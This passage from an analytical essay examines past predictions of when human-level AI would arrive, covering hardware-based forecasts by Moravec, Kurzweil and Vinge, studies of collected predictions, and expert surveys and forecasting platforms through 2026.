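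The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years. To keep his date from receding as time passed, he added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range has four years left.

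Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he counted connections between nerve cells. He multiplied 100 billion cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 20 million billion calculations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil assumed that computing power would keep doubling every year, so he still expected a personal computer to reach it by about 2020. He forecast that machines would pass the Turing test by 2029.

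### Is fast enough hardware all it takes?

The calculation gives a date for a computer, and it forecasts AGI only if suitable programs arrive at about the same time. Moravec made this assumption openly in *Power and Presence* (1998), where he wrote that intelligent machines are "paced by the growth of computing power".

He had some evidence from thirty years of computer vision. Machines that ran 1 million instructions a second could follow a white line, those that ran 10 million could follow more complex patches of grey, and those that ran 100 million could follow a road. Programs that read printed text had also improved in step with hardware. His comparison with Deep Blue was weaker evidence. Its chess chips worked at about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so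 the agreement shows little. Deep Blue also could only play chess, although by this measure it had far more power than the vision programs.

McCarthy, who had supervised Moravec's early research, disagreed. He wrote in many essays that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, so he thought the price of computing was almost no help in predicting the date. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the assumption for a different reason, in an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998). He pointed out that if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could make progress much faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others. Moravec thought that machines would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed.

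The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected. By 2025 a graphics card costing about $1,000 could perform on the order of 100 trillion simple operations a second, although these are not quite the instructions he was counting. The card alone does not give its buyer a robot with human abilities. Developers used far more computing power than that to train the most capable AI systems of the 2020s, before anyone bought access to them. Moravec had foreseen this, expecting big computers "at the factory" to learn from large training sets and customers to receive copies of the result. His forecast of hardware prices was therefore much better than the simple inference that human-level machines would follow once the hardware was cheap enough.

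### How volunteers graded Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book also contained many predictions for 2009, most of them about everyday technology. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each worked through them in a random order. One judged all 172, and the others judged as many as they chose, with a minimum of ten. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because 2009 was obviously a round figure, ten years from publication.

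| Verdict | Number of judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers found 42 per cent true or weakly true, or 48 per cent if we leave out the judgements they could not classify. A second group of volunteers was harsher and found 57 per cent false or weakly false, but Armstrong and colleagues trusted that result less because they had not randomised or blinded it. In reviews he commissioned himself, Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, or 94 and 86 per cent.

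Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by Kurzweil's score of 42 per cent. Many of his predictions were specific, such as the one that people would harvest unused computing power across the internet to make virtual supercomputers. Vaguer predictions would have scored higher but told readers less. They were not impressed by the grading Kurzweil had commissioned, which suggested that he did not learn much from his errors, and they advised readers to trust his model of steady exponential progress in computing more than his judgement.

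They were much more critical of his broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", which puts biological evolution and the history of technology on the same accelerating curve. A few different meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by millions of years, so the shape of the curve would be partly due to luck. The trend in computing does not have this problem, because it has continued through several changes of technology. Even so, Kurzweil's fair record of predicting which gadgets would exist in ten years is limited evidence about when machines will think. His predicted date for a machine passing the Turing test, 2029, has not yet arrived.

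### Deadlines since 2012

Predictions with deadlines became common again after 2012, when deep learning began to do well at recognising images. That September, at the signing of a Californian law on self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this", which meant by 2017. In April 2017 Google's sister company Waymo invited members of the public in Phoenix, Arizona, to ride in its cars with an employee ready to take over. It opened a service there without drivers in 2020. Brin was right if rides with a safety driver count; otherwise he was about three years too early.

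Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla, made a clearer prediction in April 2019, when he said "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year", though he expected approval only in some places. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Even if those rides count as autonomous, his date was five years too early, and he was overconfident about it.

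The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added that it might take ten, which people who quote him usually leave out. By 2021 programs matched specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding particular signs of disease in a scan, but not at the whole job. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, when Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His longer deadline runs out this autumn. The advice was bad whether or not that deadline is met, since a student who followed it in 2016 would have given up a career in which hospitals needed more people.

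Company leaders have also named dates for AGI or something like it. Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. That did not happen. In April 2024 he said that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would probably arrive "next year, within two years". That deadline passed in April 2026. Even Chen and colleagues, who argued in February 2026 that AGI already existed, used a much lower standard than Musk's.

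Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a more limited claim in August 2023. He thought that in two or three years a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. By August 2026 he had a good case that this had come true. But his claim was about how a model comes across in conversation, so it was neither a successful nor a failed forecast of AGI.

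Some supposed deadlines are hardly forecasts. In November 2024 an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what he was excited about in 2025. He said AGI, then added that he was expecting a child. Many people took this as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year, but he may have meant only that he looked forward to working on it.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had given a more useful answer in a 2011 interview. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. It did not arrive by 2018, an outcome to which he had given a 90 per cent chance.

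### Forecasts that were too late

People remember predictions that were too optimistic better than ones that were too pessimistic. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player of the board game Go, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. Expertise did not fully prevent the same mistake. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of its time, said in 2014 that he did not like to make predictions but guessed it would take "maybe ten years", and AlphaGo won two years later.

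The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence and could get bored of chess. Deep Blue later beat the world champion without either ability. Even self-driving cars, the standard example of a technology that arrived later than promised, at first progressed faster than people expected. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers could not easily do. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a driver follows. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with someone at the wheel to take over if necessary.

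Hut and Hofstadter both overestimated how much a machine would need to play well, whereas the founders underestimated what language and vision would require. We can't infer much about AGI from either kind of mistake alone, because a program can master one task, as chess programs did, without general intelligence.

Whether an old forecast counts as a failure can also depend on when someone checks it. In his 1988 column, Brooks mocked a 1949 book for its vision of machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. He also mocked a Stanford professor who, he wrote, had predicted in 1962 that within a year people would stop programming computers and simply talk to them in English. When Brooks returned to the column 37 years later, machines were taking dictation, translating, and writing programs on request. He still thought neither forecaster had had good grounds, since today's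 machines are vastly faster than any known in 1949. He had also looked up the professor's paper, which proposed that people would teach a new kind of computer in "the language of men". Brooks had inferred both the English and the one-year deadline himself.

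## Studies of collected predictions

Most of what we know about predictions of AGI as a group comes from one dataset that required a lot of interpretation, and any forecast in it could have been misread, as Brooks misread the Stanford professor's. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. By 2012 they had 257, including philosophical arguments such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave some kind of timeline for a machine with human-level abilities.

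Very few of the 95 forecasters had named a year and given it a 50 per cent chance, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date. For a range, he took the midpoint, so Good's "1994, plus or minus ten years" would become 1994. For a survey, he took the median respondent's answer. Some forecasters had described machines a little below the human level and others machines far above it, but he used their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

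Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder to convert to a single date, because they could mean a range that starts now, with its midpoint 15 years away, or a deadline 30 years away. Armstrong read extracts from the originals to decide, and admitted in his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that some of his choices were "somewhat arbitrary". AI Impacts pointed out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that his method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although two people who used these phrases probably didn't disagree by that much.

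### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Experts in AI or related fields made 62 of the 95 forecasts, and 21 of those 62 put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 forecasts by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Together, these make up 36 per cent of all the forecasts, or about 40 per cent if we exclude those that put AGI more than 75 years ahead.

The predicted dates varied widely, and seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that, without those seven, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Two experts' predictions often differed by fifty years.

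Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when their tasks repeat and they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts AGI may never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind, which is work of a familiar kind, and insight. Managers can estimate roughly when a video game will be finished because most of the work is grind. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had yet. If AGI needs such ideas, forecasting it is even harder, because mathematicians at least know exactly what they are trying to prove.

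When two experts disagree by fifty years, at least one must be badly wrong, so the spread is a good reason to distrust any single date. It is weaker evidence that expertise adds nothing. Non-experts may repeat dates they have heard from experts, which would make the two groups' predictions look alike however much the experts knew. The forecasters also wrote over six decades, so their dates would have differed even if everyone writing in the same year had agreed.

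### Do people predict AGI just before they die?

A popular explanation for these dates is that people hope to be saved from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk about colleagues who expected to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She had compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the two matched in every case, but Maes didn't keep the data.

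Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned Maes's observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. Under this law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. Kelly collected predictions of the "singularity", the arrival of superhuman AI and the changes that would follow it. Assuming that everyone would live to 100, he found that half of the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime.

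This version of the law is too easy to satisfy, because a 35-year-old who says "twenty years" fits it whatever her reasons. Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict AGI at about the time they can expect to die. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of their expected death. If the gaps between predicted AGI and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance.

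AI Impacts used a different test, the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted waits. If everyone expected AGI at the age of 80, a 30-year-old would forecast a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggested that the law might still hold for the mind-copying that Maes asked about, because it would save a person from death directly and human-level AI would not.

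### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts also cleaned the dataset. It removed the surveys, because a large group's median answer is a different sort of thing from one person's public statement. It also removed duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, some data collected in a biased way, and repeated predictions made by the same person less than ten years apart. After it added a few missing forecasts, the dataset had 65 entries.

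It then replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The first is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AGI is more likely than not to exist, and the second is the latest year at which it implies that AGI probably does not. Someone who says "about 2045" has given 2045 for both, while someone who says "not by 2080" has given only the second. This avoids inventing an arrival date for people who never gave one. For example, *2025 in AI predictions*, a more recent collection, quotes the technology executive Bindu Reddy as saying that true AGI is "at least 18 months away". The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method, so the choice of method changed the median by only a few years.

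The reanalysis found almost no relationship between when people made a forecast and how far away they thought AGI was, with a correlation of 0.13. If everyone since 1950 had named the same year, the correlation would have been −1, because the predicted wait would have shrunk by a year every year. Forecasts from before and after 2000 were also spread over the following decades in much the same way. The shares of the two groups predicting AGI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

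The six forecasts made before 1980 were an exception. All six gave a wait shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would was (1/2)^6, or 1.6 per cent. But that calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, and the early researchers knew one another's opinions. (Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.) The optimism also wasn't typical of the whole field, since the 63 computer scientists who answered this question in the 1972 survey gave a median estimate of 50 years.

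AI Impacts also divided the forecasters into narrower groups than Armstrong and Sotala had. These are the median years by which forecasters writing since 2000 thought AGI more likely than not.

| Group | Forecasts | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

So experts did differ from other people and from each other, although two of the groups are tiny. Armstrong and Sotala had grouped both kinds of AI researcher together, which hid an 18-year difference between them. AI Impacts attributes part of such differences to selection, because people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed soon, and it thinks this could make experts' dates too early by decades. People who work on AGI might also know more about it. We can't determine from the table alone which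 explanation is right.

### Who gets into print

People who answer a survey have not chosen the question, unlike most people who publish a date. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. It could calculate a single difference for four of them. Three gave dates later than the statements, by 23, 11 and 7 years, and one gave a date 2 years earlier. The results of the other three surveys fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts summarised the gap as roughly a decade and called the comparison non-rigorous. Two of the seven surveys were sets of interviews that were also in the dataset of statements, so those comparisons partly matched answers against themselves.

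AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* offers several reasons for such a gap. People tend to state opinions that they think others don't share. Someone who expects AGI in ten years also has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Suppose ten authors, each expecting AGI in a different decade of this century, write books about life in 2050. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a researcher will record their forecasts. The others will probably leave it out, so nobody will know what they expected.

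The people who compile a collection can add to the problem. Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also had several forecasts of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded the first answer as a forecast and ignored the other two, so if the group had been asked about 40 years, the dataset would have shown forecasts of 40 years.

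A ten-year bias matters for estimating what researchers expect, but it is small compared with the disagreement among their predictions, which have a standard deviation of 26 years.

### Failed forecasts compared with all forecasts

Fifteen of the original 95 predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each of the fifteen was made and the date it gave, and found that the graph had an "uncanny similarity" to those for experts and non-experts. They concluded that recent forecasters were quite likely making the same mistakes as their predecessors. Armstrong argued in his blog post that unbiased, well-informed experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to arrive at the same pattern of dates as people who had been wrong.

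AI Impacts rejected this inference because forecasts with short horizons fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict when AGI will arrive. One says in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. At the end of 2010, AGI does not exist, and a researcher checks all twelve forecasts.

| Made in | 10-year forecast | 20-year forecast | 30-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
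| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 |
| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 |
| 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 | Open until 2040 |

Of the six failed forecasts, three were for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30, while the full set has four of each. The failed forecasts have an average predicted wait of about 17 years, compared with 20 for the full set, even though people made the same forecasts in every round.

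Now suppose the failed forecasts and the full set do look the same. The full set must then contain 10-, 20- and 30-year forecasts in the ratio 3:2:1. The first three rounds supplied three of each, so the forecasters of 2010 must have made more short forecasts than long ones. For example, they could have made six 10-year forecasts, three 20-year forecasts and no 30-year forecasts, which would bring the totals to nine, six and three. A close match would therefore suggest that recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

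The problem would disappear if the rounds were a century apart, because each round's forecasts would have failed by the time the next round began. In the real dataset, the typical wait and the typical gap between forecasts are both around twenty years.

AI Impacts still found that forecasts from before and after 2000 were very similar when it compared them directly. It counted this as some evidence against recent methods, if the earlier methods were poor. Armstrong and Sotala compared graphs, one of which contained only fifteen forecasts, so the similarity they saw was probably too rough to support a conclusion either way.

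Armstrong had noticed one difference between the graphs himself. The failed forecasts included no very long ones, because before the 1990s nobody in the collection had given a date more than fifty years ahead. In the early decades, people who doubted that AGI was coming tended to call it impossible. Because they gave no date, they don't appear on the graph, which makes the early forecasters as a whole look more hopeful than they were.

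### Three groups of forecasters

The collection's 65 entries are also less varied than they might seem. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser grouped them by source and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about the singularity and the use of technology to transform human beings. The other 23 came from Alexander Kruel's interviews about AI with scientists and other thinkers in 2011 and 2012.

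Muehlhauser put the number of remaining entries at 29, but that brings the total to 75, ten more than the collection contains. The three named groups have 46 entries in total, which is 71 per cent of 65 but 61 per cent of 75. His "about 70%" is therefore consistent with a total of 65, and the number of remaining entries should probably be 19.

The search itself may explain the concentration. MIRI paid for it, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was active on the futurists' mailing lists. MIRI also created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts among, say, machine-learning researchers would have found quite different forecasts. Wang and Potter also did much of their work without the original texts, and Muehlhauser often found that a later account of a forecast did not match the original.

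So more than a third of the entries are answers to roughly the same questions, given within two years, and over a quarter are from people who had been discussing the subject with one another. People in such groups can make similar forecasts because they share assumptions, so the 65 entries provide much less evidence than 65 independent opinions would.

### Always twenty years away

In the older collection of forecasts, which Armstrong and Sotala studied, the typical predicted wait for AGI did not shrink as the years passed. This partly supports the common joke that AGI is always twenty years away, though nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala describe the usual explanation, which is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and will have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. Some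 recent forecasts are far shorter. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a statement by Musk that year that superintelligence might arrive within months, and if not, "next year for sure".

One possible reason is that the forecasts contained no information about AGI. Much happened in AI between 1990 and 2010, and if forecasts had depended on it, the typical predicted wait would probably have changed. AI Impacts found little support for one version of this explanation, in which forecasters choose dates far enough away to protect their reputations.

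The other possibility is that the forecasters had a reasonable exponential prior, under which the expected wait never changes. If AGI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any year in which it does not yet exist, there is always an even chance that it will arrive within the next twenty years. Someone who believed this could have said "twenty years away" in 1952, 1972 and 1992. In 1952 she would have given a one in eight chance (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) to the sixty years without AGI that followed, so she would have no strong reason to think she had been wrong. Someone who said the same thing on those dates, but was 90 per cent sure each time that AGI would arrive within twenty years, would have given those sixty years a chance of one in a thousand.

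This defence works best for people who know very little. A forecaster who has heard only that AGI does not exist yet can reasonably repeat her estimate. But a researcher who has followed the field for twenty years has seen some methods succeed and others fail, and it would be a coincidence if the good and bad news had cancelled out exactly. If she still predicts that AGI is twenty years away, she should be able to explain why her estimate has not changed.

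We can't tell from the dataset how many forecasters were like her, because it mostly contains predictions from different people. If one person said in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and another said in 2010 that it would arrive in 2030, the predicted wait is 20 years both times, although neither person has changed a forecast. AI Impacts also removed most cases in which someone made a second prediction within ten years. To find out whether forecasters learn from events, we would need repeated forecasts from the same people, with a probability attached to each date.

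## Surveys of researchers and standing crowd forecasts

Surveys avoid some of the weaknesses of a collection of published statements. A surveyor chooses a group in advance, asks everyone in it the same question, and can ask for probabilities as well as dates. Surveys also include people with nothing striking to say, which may be one reason they have tended to give dates for AGI about a decade later than public statements do. The answers are still opinions, though, and people who are good at building AI systems may not be good at forecasting AI progress.

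### What computer scientists said in 1972

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 63 computer scientists how long it would take to build machines with human-level intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50. (Rounding brings the total to 101.) The median answer was 50 years.

That median is rough, because Michie's respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, with nothing between 20 years and 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) suggests that some of them may have preferred to say 35 years and rounded up to 50. If we spread the 32 per cent who chose 50 years evenly between 20 and 50, the median falls to about 42 years. But the missing options can't explain why 42 per cent chose more than 50 years, since they could have chosen 50.

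So not everyone in the early decades of AI expected success within a generation. MIRI's original collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, and Grace argues that if those forecasters disagreed with Michie's 63, they were the outliers. Michie's respondents also expected a longer wait than those in almost all surveys over the next four decades, which typically gave 30 to 40 years. But we can't infer from the survey what researchers thought in 1957, because by 1972 they had seen sixteen years of difficulties. Michie's respondents weren't especially accurate. Predictions of 20 years or less had proved too early by 1992, and by most definitions predictions of 50 years had proved too early by 2022.

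### Four surveys by AI Impacts

Nobody is known to have run another survey on human-level AI for about thirty years. Then, for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or "never". The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people named very distant years and nobody could name a year in the past. If one person in a group of 100 changes her answer from 2100 to 5000, the mean rises by 29 years, but the median doesn't change as long as 2100 was already later than most people's answers.

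AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions four times since 2016, inviting researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It asks when they expect HLMI in the demanding sense, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait from the survey |
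|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 years |

The latest results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had answered. The date of 2042 therefore does not reflect any model released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

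Each of these dates, which writers often call medians, is the year in which the average of the respondents' forecasts reaches 50 per cent, not the middle answer in a list. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have set chances of existing, while others gave its chances of existing by set years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Suppose that one researcher is certain HLMI will exist by 2040, a second gives it a 40 per cent chance by then and a third gives it 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the group's date is 2040, even if the second researcher would not give HLMI a 50 per cent chance until 2060.

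Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. *2022 AI expert survey results* gives the 2022 survey's date as 2059, while AI Impacts' later account gives 2060. That one-year difference hardly matters, but choices about how to ask the question have changed the date by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

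AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. In the 2024 survey, those dates were 2042 and 2098. The gap between the two dates was more than a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024.

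Machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers really expected two generations to pass between machines doing everything better than people, including AI research, and the last occupations becoming automatable. The researchers who ran the survey were also puzzled.

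*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the two questions to different participants, so no individual gave contradictory dates. But the participants came from the same pool of researchers, and a gap of decades is too large to be explained by who happened to get which question.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, participants estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a very difficult job first probably leads people to give a later date, whereas people asked about "every task" may picture the tasks they know best, such as writing code, and forget the awkward ones. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still considers the reason for the gap unclear, although differences in definition and wording may contribute.

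The two groups disagreed much less about how soon HLMI or full automation might happen. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, only ten years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median answers for full automation of 50 years for a 10 per cent chance, 100 years for 50 per cent and 200 years for 90 per cent. Respondents seem to have used these round numbers to mean "a very long time", and may have done little to calculate when particular problems would be solved.

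*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts this gap among the framing effects that limit how much we can learn from surveys. In the latest survey, the gap is almost three times as large as the change in the forecast HLMI date since 2016. People can cite the same survey to argue that AI researchers expect human-level machines in about fifteen years or in about seventy.

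### Who replies, and who receives an invitation

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey did not reply, which could skew the results if their views differ from those of the people who did. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that they do, since researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk might be less likely to open a survey about it.

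The same could be true of researchers who think HLMI is too remote to be worth discussing. If those who expect it by 2042 were twice as likely to reply as those who expect it later, an even split among the replies would mean that only a third of all the researchers expect it by 2042. Nobody has shown that reply rates differ by anywhere near this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are, partly because AI Impacts had not described them fully enough.

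The invitations could also make the date too late. Leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names, so it probably reaches too few of the people who build the most capable systems, and they may expect faster progress. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, where the study was carried out, with American adults. It found that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

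Like the earlier forecasters who worked on AGI, Anthropic's staff may know more than other people, or may have joined because they were already optimistic. Many of them will also gain financially if the company succeeds. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from AGI conferences also gave an earlier median date (2040) than highly cited AI researchers (2050).

### A panel that answers repeatedly

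The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. Because the institute returns to the same people, it can see whether individuals change their minds. AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so the date it reports can also change because different people replied.

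The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

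These dates are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone might give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. She would then be giving it only a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and her even-chance date without the condition would be later.

The panel's dates are also later than AI Impacts' date of 2042. The panel's definition can't explain the gap, because it is easier to meet, leaving out physical jobs and not requiring machines to be cheaper than people. The gap may come from who is on the panel, or from the need for most of its members to agree. Agreement might not come until years after AGI exists, since people can disagree for a long time, as they have over Astra.

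Questions about what panelists will say later have caused confusion before. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented an earlier round, readers objected to the claim that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. The institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. Someone certain that 23 per cent would say so could answer "23 per cent" while giving no chance that most would. The institute corrected its wording.

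Superforecasters also expected an earlier date for a more limited achievement, an AI system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Medians can hide wide disagreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts on the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at only 30 per cent.

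### Metaculus and the effect of easier targets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. It combines the forecasts into a running estimate, so its dates are more current than AI Impacts' latest, which were nearly two years old when they came out. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900.

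To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a type of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore an Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question's requirements include passing a tougher Turing test and assembling a model car from its instructions, but neither question is about doing every job.

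The forecast date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI systems were improving quickly. Forecasters may have pushed the date back because they doubt that anyone will carry out the required tests soon, even if they think better of AI than they did a year ago. A system must meet all four conditions to count, and few companies have much reason to prove that one model can do so, particularly when one condition involves an old video game. The Turing test condition is based on a competition that no longer runs. The people forecasting may also have changed.

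In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a looser definition and got much earlier dates. It asked about AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought such AI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years.

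In the same poll, 52.4 per cent said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If all 103 respondents answered both questions, 54 thought AGI needed a breakthrough and 68 thought it already existed or would within five years. The two groups total 122, so at least 19 people must be in both. They either expect the breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened. The sample is too small to represent AI researchers in general, but it shows that people who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't always expect a long wait.

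### Do the dates move faster than the calendar?

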